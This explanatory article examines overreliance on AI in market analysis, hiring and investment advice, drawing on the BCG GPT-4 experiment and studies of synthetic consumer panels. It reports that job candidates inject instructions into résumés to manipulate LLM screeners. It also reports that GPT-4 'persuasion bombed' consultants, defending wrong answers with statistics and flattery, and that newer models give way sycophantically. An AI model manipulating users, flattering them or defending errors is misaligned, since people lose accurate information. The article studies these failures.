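# Overreliance on AI in market analysis, hiring and investment advice

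## What overreliance means and how to measure it

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement, or a feasible check, would have done better. Underreliance means overriding or ignoring output that is right. Both have become ordinary business problems because staff now give a lot of analytical work to large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, AI systems trained on text that write answers and analyses on request. A person usually still makes the decision, so the result depends on both the quality of the model's output and how that person uses it.

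Businesses use LLMs to analyse markets, assess job candidates and recommend investments. In each case, someone gives the model a request (the prompt), the model returns a document that looks finished, and someone, often a different person, acts on it.

### From prompt to decision

Official figures do not directly measure the use of AI in market analysis. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used US Census Bureau survey data and found that 18% of American firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among the firms with AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 45% in strategy and business development, the functions most likely to need market analysis. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of roughly 10%. Older figures are not directly comparable because, until November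 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, give more direct evidence. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that many of the product's users do business and market research with it, especially in finance and insurance, though this makes up a fairly small share of their messages.

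Suppose a food company is deciding whether to sell chilled ready meals in Poland. An analyst asks an LLM for the market's size, its growth rate and a recommendation, and gets back four pages with a table, a dozen references and advice to enter the market. The analyst can check the references and the table's arithmetic. Some of the references may be hallucinations, which are statements or sources that an LLM makes up and presents as real. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models express hallucinations in the same fluent and often confident language as factual statements. The analyst then condenses the four pages into two slides and leaves out the references. The product director approves the launch based on the slides. The director could still ask where the growth rate came from, but nothing on the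 slides would show if it covered only the large cities instead of the whole country.

On hiring, *The State of AI in HR 2026* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, an American association for the profession. Some 39% said that their HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported it in recruiting, where its uses include extracting data from résumés and matching candidates to jobs. Few firms admit to letting software decide. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, an article in CPA Practice Advisor, reports a survey by Resume Genius, a résumé company with an interest in the subject, in which 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

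*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) sets out a reference design for screening job applications with AI. Software collects the applications and prepares the text. The model then compares each résumé with the job requirements under the firm's screening rules, and returns a score, a ranking or a shortlist recommendation. The system stores the assessment for a recruiter to review and act on. A person can catch a mistake when writing the rules, when checking that the software has read the résumé properly, and at the final review. But the final review covers only the applications the recruiter opens. If 300 people apply and the recruiter opens the 30 with the highest scores, nobody looks at a good candidate ranked 140th. Candidates can also try to manipulate the model by embedding instructions in their résumés. In Roy and colleagues' tests, these instructions succeeded about 96% of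 the time, but less than 6% of the time after the researchers separated résumé text from instructions and specified who could change the rules.

Investment advice has moved fastest, at least in Britain. Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026) reports that 40% of advisers said their firm was using or implementing AI for assessing and reporting suitability, the legal standard that advice must fit the client's whole situation. That was up from 11% a year earlier. American advisers looked more cautious. PLANADVISER's *RIAs Lead Financial Advisers in AI Tool Use* describes an ISS Market Intelligence survey of 466 advisers, in which 42% of those who used AI used it for investment research and 19% for recommendations and portfolio construction. Fund managers were similarly cautious. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026 and found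 that 55% had built AI into at least one investment process, but InvestmentNews's *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reported that it was hardly used in portfolio construction or trading.

In investment advice, the prompt is a client's profile. Say the client is 58, has moderate savings, tolerates some risk and must pay a large tax bill in two years. The model returns a portfolio of 70% shares and 30% bonds, with a draft letter that mentions all of these facts. The adviser reads the letter, the client signs, and the firm places the trades. An adviser who remembers the tax bill can ask why none of the money is in cash, and the client might ask too. A compliance officer who later reads only the letter will find all the right facts in it and may not notice that the portfolio holds no cash for the tax bill.

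### Followed or overridden

Any of these outputs can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or override it, which gives four combinations.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right decision | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance, if the person's own judgement or a feasible check would have done better | Right decision, if the person's replacement is right |

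Researchers studied both overreliance and underreliance long before LLMs existed. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the two concepts to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. The idea of underreliance also owes much to research on algorithm aversion, people's habit of ignoring accurate recommendations from a machine. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Overreliance is a behaviour that automation bias can cause, but a person can also overrely out of haste, or because the boss treats the software as an authority.

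Neither overreliance nor underreliance is always the more common mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show how much more common one mistake was than the other. They do show that reducing overreliance alone would not have prevented all of those teams' losses.

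The condition in the lower left cell of the table needs some defence, because many researchers omit it and count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call that outcome-graded reliance and object that it judges people by something they could not know at the time. They prefer to grade the strategy, so that deferring to the AI is appropriate when its expected performance is better than the person's own. Suppose a recruiter would pick correctly 70% of the time unaided and has a tool that is right 90% of the time. If nothing suggests that a given assessment is wrong, the recruiter does best to follow the tool every time, and will be wrong in one case in ten. Outcome grading counts all of those errors as overreliance, while strategy grading counts none of them. But strategy grading can be too lenient. The tool's good average does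 not excuse a recruiter who could have found the mistake by opening the résumé, which is why the definition includes the feasible check.

### Why agreement proves little

A high rate of agreement with the AI is not in itself evidence of overreliance. A director who agrees with 95% of a model's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, but may also have reached the same conclusions alone, or may be reviewing a model that is right 95% of the time. Good results don't rule out overreliance, because users of an accurate system can score well by accepting everything it suggests, without telling good advice from bad, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

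Experimenters avoid this problem by asking for a judgement first, then showing the AI's answer, then asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses that sequence to define overreliance as a change from a correct first decision to the AI's wrong one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates acceptance rates only from cases of initial disagreement, because reliance can't be measured when the first decision already matches the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two common summary measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates and measures how far people move from their first answer towards the AI's. If an analyst first values a market at €40 million, the model estimates €60 million and the analyst settles on €55 million, the analyst has moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75.

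These measures work better for single answers than for four-page memos. An LLM's memo can be right about market size and wrong about growth, and the analyst may keep its structure, rewrite half of its claims and ask six follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, and judging the eventual outcome as well as the output. Researchers usually can't calculate a switch fraction from ordinary office work, because people rarely write down what they thought before they asked the model.

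### When review raises accuracy

Most firms rely on human review, an arrangement in which a person sees the AI's output and can change it before it takes effect. Whether review improves matters is partly arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are right. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and let *f* be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review repairs a share (1 − *a*)*d* of all cases and spoils a share *af*. It raises accuracy only if

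(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs corrects 40 cases and spoils 45. That leaves 895 right, fewer than with no review. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs corrects 60 cases and spoils 18, which leaves 942 right.

Rearranged, the condition is *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). At 75% accuracy, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At 90% the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely, and at 99% more than ninety-nine times. As models improve, review gets harder to justify on accuracy alone, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and more chances to change correct outputs by mistake.

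Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment whose results can be put into the formula. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, and were right in about 64% of cases. To match the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation, they needed to override wrong advice at three times the rate of right advice.

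Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. They scored 67%, against 62% for those who saw only the recommendation. They gained by following right advice more often, even though they overrode wrong advice less often (35% of the time against 44%). GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, but this hardly affects the result because the researchers set the accuracy themselves. A bigger limitation is that, although all participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have overridden the advice more wisely. The study also had no group without AI, so 64% may still be better than these people would have managed alone. That would fit the wider record as summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and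 colleagues, 2026), which reports that people usually do better with AI than without it, but that the two together often do worse than the stronger of them would alone.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but their harm often differs. If missing an error is *k* times as harmful as changing a correct output to a wrong one, review is worthwhile when *k*(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*. Ignoring the reviewer's time, the reviewer who left 895 cases right is worth having once *k* exceeds 1.125. A firm that fears a lawsuit over one bad pension recommendation may reasonably accept many needless changes.

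Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, treat checking as a signal detection problem, in which an observer must tell a signal from noise. They score a candidate on both the errors corrected and the true statements wrongly changed, because a test that counted only the errors caught would give a high score to someone who suspects everything. Their measure of sensitivity converts both rates to *z*-scores, which are positions on the normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A score of zero means that the person changes right and wrong output equally often. The two imaginary reviewers above score about 1.4 and 2.3, and Mishra and colleagues' participants score about 0.3.

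To learn these rates, a firm needs cases with known answers, including errors planted among true but surprising statements. Few firms seem close to having these. In SHRM's survey, 56% said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of finance professionals merely believed that an AI error had got past review.

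### Errors that a reviewer can and cannot see

A single detection rate also combines different kinds of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether a reviewer is able to notice a cue and whether the cue is present at all. Some errors are visible in the output itself, such as a dead link, a column with the wrong total, or a portfolio whose parts add up to 104%. Roy and colleagues found that LLM screeners' decisions often diverge from the reasons they give, and a recruiter can see such a contradiction by reading both.

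Other errors can be found only by checking the document against outside data. Examples are the growth rate that covers only the large cities and, for a reviewer who has not seen the client's file, the portfolio that leaves out the tax bill. The document reads well and is internally consistent, so the reviewer needs some other reason to check the original statistics, the résumé or the client's file.

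Some problems appear only across many outputs. A single rejection can look reasonable even when the tool rejects one group of applicants twice as often as another. Roy and colleagues found that when they asked models to choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one the model picked. A recruiter who looks at one such comparison sees only the model's choice and a plausible explanation. To detect the effect, someone has to run the comparison in both orders, for enough pairs to rule out chance.

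Reviewers can't catch errors that don't show in the material in front of them, however carefully they read. The better of the two imaginary reviewers catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs. If only half of the AI's 100 errors are visible on the page, that reviewer repairs 30 cases instead of 60 and leaves 912 right instead of 942. If only a quarter are visible, the reviewer repairs 15 cases but still wrongly changes 18 correct outputs, which leaves the firm with 897 right, slightly fewer than the 900 it would have had without any review.

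## Consultants who analysed a company with GPT-4

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, took part in an experiment on business analysis with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable LLM. They made up about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. The researchers released a working paper that September, and *Organization Science* published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026).

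About half of the consultants did product-development work that GPT-4 handled well. The rest advised a fictitious company on a problem the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail. Consultants who used GPT-4 did the product work faster and better than those without it, but they gave the company wrong advice more than twice as often.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. As an incentive, everyone who made an honest effort earned credit towards their annual bonus, except the bottom 5%. Supervisors of the top 20% also heard how well those consultants had done.

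### Where GPT-4 helped

The 385 consultants on the product side had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The assignment had 18 parts, including a list of ideas, a segmentation of the footwear market, a press release and a memo to staff. Business students graded each answer from 1 to 10. The group without AI averaged 4.4. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 30% higher, and those who also had the prompt training scored 34% higher. The group without AI finished 82% of the parts, compared with 91% for those with GPT-4 alone and 93% for those who also had the training. Both GPT-4 groups reached the last part roughly 20 minutes sooner. Consultants who had done worst at baseline gained most, but the better half gained too.

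Graders may just like the way LLMs write, so the researchers tested for this. Adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes hardly changed the result. Design students with experience of footwear then regraded all 18 parts and found even larger gains. But when they judged only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gain shrank to 12–14%. GPT-4 clearly helped, but some of the 30% gain probably came from presentation.

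### The case built to defeat GPT-4

The other 373 consultants had to tell a clothing company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth, and how to improve the brand they chose. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. BCG uses similar cases to test job applicants.

Consultants had to read both the spreadsheet and the interview notes closely to pick the right brand, because the notes contained details that changed what the figures meant. The spreadsheet looked complete, so it was easy to pick the wrong brand from the figures alone. GPT-4 tended to pick the wrong brand even when the prompt contained the instructions, figures and interviews, and the researchers had run several rounds of pretests to make sure of this.

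In an invented example of such a case, the spreadsheet shows that brand A's sales grew from €40 million to €52 million in three years, or 30%, while brand B's grew from €60 million to €63 million, or 5%. In one of the interviews, a sales manager mentions that the company moved a sportswear line worth €10 million a year from B to A. Without that move, A would have grown by 5% and B by 22%. Anyone who checked a memo recommending A for its faster growth against the spreadsheet would find no mistake. To find the error, they would also have to check whether anything in the interviews affected the growth rates.

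The three groups' average results were:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the consultants with GPT-4 were right about 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than those without it. (The article's abstract calls this "19% less likely", but in relative terms the fall is about 23%.)

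The control group makes this unusually good evidence of overreliance. Most consultants could solve the case with the documents they had, so they would have done better using their own judgement than accepting GPT-4's answer, and they could feasibly have checked that answer. This is true of the group but not of every consultant, since about 16 in 100 would have been wrong without AI. GPT-4 therefore accounts for roughly 19 of the 35 in 100 who were wrong with it.

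If GPT-4 offered nearly everyone the wrong brand, as the researchers intended, about two thirds of the consultants rejected its choice or steered it to a better one. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people judging used-car prices overrode only 39% of the wrong advice. But the consultants' false override rate, the share of correct advice they would reject, is unknown because the brand case included no correct recommendation.

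The prompt training seems to have made the consultants even less accurate. The trained group was right about 11 percentage points less often than the group with GPT-4 alone, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the training had no effect. The trained consultants also spent five minutes less on the case. On the product assignment, the training slightly improved the results. It may have taught people to get more out of GPT-4 without teaching them when to doubt it, or it may have made them trust it more. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

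The researchers describe GPT-4's abilities as a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a consultant. A consultant who has just seen GPT-4 segment a market competently has little reason to expect it to do badly at comparing brands.

### Wrong advice that reads well

Two sets of graders, BCG consultants and business students, also scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. They gave higher scores to recommendations written with GPT-4, whether or not the recommended brand was correct.

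Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, the advice of those without AI scored an average of 5.3 out of 10. After adjustment for differences between the groups, GPT-4 added about 1.8 points, or 1.4 for those who also had the prompt training. Wrong advice written with GPT-4 therefore scored around 7, higher than the average of just under 6 for correct advice written without AI. The estimates are rough because only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, but the direction is clear.

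A manager who chose between these recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong one. The same risk applies to a product director who approves a launch after reading two slides. Good writing used to be at least a weak sign that the author had thought a problem through, but in this experiment it was a poor guide to whether the analysis was right.

### Asking GPT-4 to check itself

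Six researchers, including Steven Randazzo and Katherine Kellogg, studied what happened when BCG consultants doubted an LLM's answers and questioned them in the same chat. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts on what looks like the same brand case. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, reports 132 attempts at validation.

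These figures probably describe different parts of one dataset. In the original experiment, 119 consultants had GPT-4 alone for the brand case and 125 had it with the training, 244 in total. The 72 would then be those who challenged an answer. The 4,339 prompts fit this reading, since they average about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, which is hard to manage in half an hour. If so, seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, though some may have checked its answer against the documents without mentioning it there.

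The researchers read the chats exchange by exchange. Consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing. The researchers sorted the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three categories of credibility, logic and emotion. Appeals to credibility included apologising for an error but calling it minor, and setting out calculations at length. Appeals to logic included new comparisons and precise-looking figures that favoured the original brand. Appeals to emotion included praising the consultant's judgement, echoing their wording and writing about what "we" should do.

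When a consultant first questioned its answer, GPT-4 added statistics in support of the same brand. After further questions it produced apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultant still objected, the replies used a wider mix of all three kinds of appeal. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to Skills4Good AI, challenges led to escalation rather than correction in all 132 attempts.

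This could mislead someone. In the invented case above, a consultant might ask whether the growth figures for brand A are reliable. A long reply with a corrected decimal, a new table and the same recommendation would seem like a check, even though nobody had looked at the interviews again.

### Did the arguing change anyone's decision?

Some accounts treat the study as proof that the arguments worked. Newsroom America's *Harvard Gazette Highlights 'Persuasion Bombing' Risk as AI Spreads in Workplaces* (2026) describes a tactic that can make experts go along with mistakes. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". The summary of the researchers' own article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, makes the weaker claim that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override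 their own judgement.

The chats show what GPT-4 wrote after a challenge, but they don't by themselves show what the consultants then decided, and Walsh doesn't report how many of the 72 submitted the wrong brand. Even that number wouldn't show whether GPT-4's arguing did harm. People who challenge an answer may be more careful than others, or may already have noticed the clue in the interviews, so they could do better than their colleagues even if the arguing did harm. A proper test would randomly give some consultants a model that defends its answers and others a model that lists the evidence for and against. The BCG experiment randomised only access to GPT-4 and the prompt training, so the 19-point loss combines the effects of a wrong first answer, less time on the case and any later arguing.

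Arguing was probably not the main cause. About 85 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand. If the 72 challengers were wrong as often as everyone else, about 25 of those mistakes followed a challenge. Challengers would account for half of the mistakes only if about 60% of them got the case wrong.

Other experiments do show that LLMs can change minds in conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran almost 19,000 conversations and found that AI persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Giving many statistics, as GPT-4 did in the BCG chats, therefore seems a plausible way to win an argument.

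People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant debated a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with an LLM, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in arguing.

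LLMs can also persuade people of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised participants' belief in it, but instructing the LLM to be accurate greatly reduced this effect.

The researchers in all three projects set out to persuade people, whereas the consultants used GPT-4 on its default settings and had the documents that would settle the question. The experiments make it more likely that GPT-4's replies swayed some of the consultants, but they can't show how many.

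### Models that give way

Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, objects that the study's brand case may not have a correct answer, so GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position. The objection has some force, because the case was fictitious and BCG staff decided what counted as right. But 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the same recommendation, which would be surprising if the choice were a matter of taste.

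The other, more serious objection is that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much of the later research describes the opposite problem, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested how models respond over several turns when someone argues for a right or a wrong answer, and found a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) reports that the university's researchers tested seven models and found that they gave way to misinformed pressure. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, also cite a Stanford study in which 11 models endorsed users' behaviour in personal disputes much more often than people did.

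The two problems can occur together. GPT-4 agreed with the consultants' remarks and praised them but kept its recommendation, so its friendly tone did not mean it had changed its answer. A stubborn model and a compliant one are equally unhelpful to someone who wants to know whether an answer is right.

Challenging a model's answers is useful only if the model changes a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and, when challenged, keeps 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The answers it keeps are then right 76% of the time, so the challenge gives the user almost no information. If a more compliant model with the same accuracy keeps only 40% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones, the answers it keeps are right 77% of the time, and 73% of the answers it changes were right as well. If the model instead kept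 95% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, the answers it kept would be right 90% of the time.

A firm can measure these two rates by challenging a model on questions with known answers. Without them, its staff can't tell how much to trust a confident second reply. According to Walsh, the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and having a separate LLM criticise the output. In the brand case, a consultant could have checked the facts by rereading the interview notes.

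### How far the result carries

The 19-point loss comes from one task that the researchers had tuned against one model, and it is not an estimate of how often AI harms consulting work. The plan they preregistered didn't mention a jagged frontier, so the experiment illustrates that idea more than it tests it. To map the frontier, they would have needed many tasks chosen without regard to their likely results.

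Whether a firm gains from using an LLM depends on how often it meets cases like this one. Suppose the LLM raises accuracy by 5 points on the tasks it handles well and lowers it by 19 on tasks like the brand case. Access to it then improves average accuracy as long as fewer than about one task in five is like the brand case. If only one in a hundred is, those tasks lower average accuracy by about 0.2 points, although the rare failure may be expensive.

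The setting also differed from ordinary consulting. No client acted on the advice, and no manager sent it back with questions. The participants were early in their careers, and senior staff might have noticed more errors, since those with a year or less at BCG were about 12 points less likely to solve the case, with or without AI. BCG rewards quality within a deadline rather than speed, so firms that pay for speed might see even less checking.

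Current models very probably have different weaknesses from GPT-4's. The researchers expect more tasks to come within reach as new models appear, and the models of 2026 are far better at combining figures with long documents. A current model may therefore not fail the brand case, and the 2023 error rates are not a sound basis for predicting its performance. It is less clear that people have become better at noticing when a model is wrong. Mishra and colleagues' participants accepted most of the wrong advice even from the much newer GPT-5.1, though they had no interview notes to consult.

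## Market research with AI-generated consumers

Firms that use LLMs to generate interviews and survey answers have no record of real people to check, whereas the BCG consultants had interview notes. A synthetic respondent is an LLM that answers survey questions in place of a consumer, and a few hundred of them make up a synthetic panel. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand people, describes such panels as routine in commercial practice.

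Companies normally test a product idea by showing it to a few hundred people and asking how likely they are to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers help managers decide which ideas to develop, which features to include, what to charge and whom to advertise to. Companies can use synthetic panels of AI-generated consumers to help make the same decisions at lower cost. The consultancy Bain, which builds synthetic panels for clients, reports that US Bank uses them to refine advertising campaigns and that the retailer Target tries out products and promotions on them before live tests on its websites. Bain also points out that human surveys suffer from fraud, bots and people who say one thing and do another.

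### From a persona to a rating

The simplest synthetic respondent is a prompt with a few demographic facts. *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025), a report for the survey company Verasight, gives the example of a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida with some college education, a middling income, moderate views and Republican leanings. The researchers tell the model to answer as this man would, then give it a question, such as how much he spends on coffee each week, and a list of permitted answers. They repeat this for every persona and count the answers.

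A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from data about one particular person, such as past survey answers, an interview or a purchase history. Researchers usually put the data into the prompt and ask the model a new question. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) compared prompts that contained people's original questions and answers with prompts that summarised them. The prompts with the originals were about two and a half times as long but produced more accurate twins. One summary, for example, reduced a woman's answer about getting annoyed, the lowest of six options, to a statement that she did not get annoyed.

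Turning a reply into a rating is harder than it looks. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, found that when they asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models typically answered 3, while real consumers mostly gave 4s and 5s. Their alternative is semantic similarity rating. The model first replies in words, for example that it would probably buy the toothpaste because the price isn't bad. A second model converts the reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference statements that run from a firm no to a firm yes. The researchers then calculate how similar the reply is to each statement. If *s*ᵣ is its similarity to statement *r*, *m* is the lowest of the five similarities and *S* is their sum, the probability of rating *r* is essentially

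*p*ᵣ = (*s*ᵣ − *m*) / (*S* − 5*m*)

Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.54, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.66. The reply then counts as 0% a 1, 8% a 2, 20% a 3, 40% a 4 and 32% a 5, which averages 3.96. Without subtracting *m*, all five ratings would come out almost equally likely, because even opposite statements about buying something have similar vectors. The researchers average the result over six sets of reference statements and then over all respondents.

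Maier and colleagues, who work at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, tested the method on 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human participants. They report that it reached 90% of human test–retest reliability. They repeatedly split the real participants in each survey into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings across the 57 products. That correlation is the most a synthetic panel could be expected to achieve, and the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the real ones was 90% as high. If the two halves correlated at 0.7, for example, the synthetic and real ratings would correlate at 0.63. This does not mean that 90% of synthetic consumers answered as real ones did. The researchers also tuned the reference statements to these 57 surveys, so they don't know how well the same statements would work elsewhere.

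### What 500 answers added

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University report the broadest test of whether detailed personal data makes synthetic respondents more like real people. They used an American panel whose members had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and responses to prices. In spring 2025, 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as online privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. GPT-4.1 then answered the new studies' questions, acting as each person's digital twin, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The journal *Science Advances* has published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

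The researchers compared twins and people on 164 outcomes they had registered in advance. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

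| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No LLM, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds, since random answers scored 63%. Giving GPT-4.1 the person's 500 answers raised its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information about the person, and by only 0.2 points over the demographic prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

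Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. That would help a firm choose which customers to send an offer to, but not estimate how many will accept.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The first is insufficient individuation. The answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal data than to those of the twins' human counterparts. The second is stereotyping, as the twins' answers were closer still to those of the demographic personas. The third is representation bias, meaning that the twins were more accurate for some groups, particularly people with more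 education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias. The twins' answers expressed more trust in other people and more favourable views of technology than their human counterparts' did, for instance rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. The fifth is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers showed more knowledge than their human counterparts' did, and they did not show the compromise effect, shoppers' tendency to prefer a middle option to the extremes.

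Managers may not anticipate these errors. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The range of these predictions included the true effect on people in all five experiments, but the effect on the twins in only two.

Newer models in the same study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Part of the difficulty is that the personal data contain little information about how individuals will answer. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on the same records plus up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Demographics may contain even less information. *RealCompanion* cites a 2026 finding that they explain about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people respond.

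The best counter-evidence comes from a Stanford-led project that interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The revised version of its paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1. On a standard survey of American attitudes, personas with only demographic data matched people's answers 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always giving the most common answer (59.3%). Twins with interviews and earlier survey answers matched 72.8%. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins closed two thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer score and people's own consistency.

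Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, several of them from the Columbia study. The richer data roughly halved seven of the eight, including the narrow spread of answers, but left hyper-rationality unchanged. It also did not improve predictions in games played for real money. Because shoppers spend real money, this result may matter more to market researchers than the gain in predicting attitudes.

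### Errors behind a correct average

Suppose the food company considering chilled ready meals in Poland tests a curry on 100 people, half of them under 40. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that people in the same age group all give the same rating.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Average | Share rating it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real consumers | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Synthetic panel A | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0% |
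| Synthetic panel B | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 50% |

Both synthetic panels have exactly the right average. If the company relied on panel A, it would probably drop a meal that half of its customers like. Panel B also has the right spread, but if the company relied on it, it would advertise to the wrong age group.

A synthetic panel can also rank products in the wrong order. If real consumers rate the curry 3.0, a soup 3.2 and a stew 3.4, while a third synthetic panel rates them 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0, both sets of ratings average 3.2. The Columbia formula gives an accuracy of 93% for these product averages, yet the company would launch the curry, the least popular meal.

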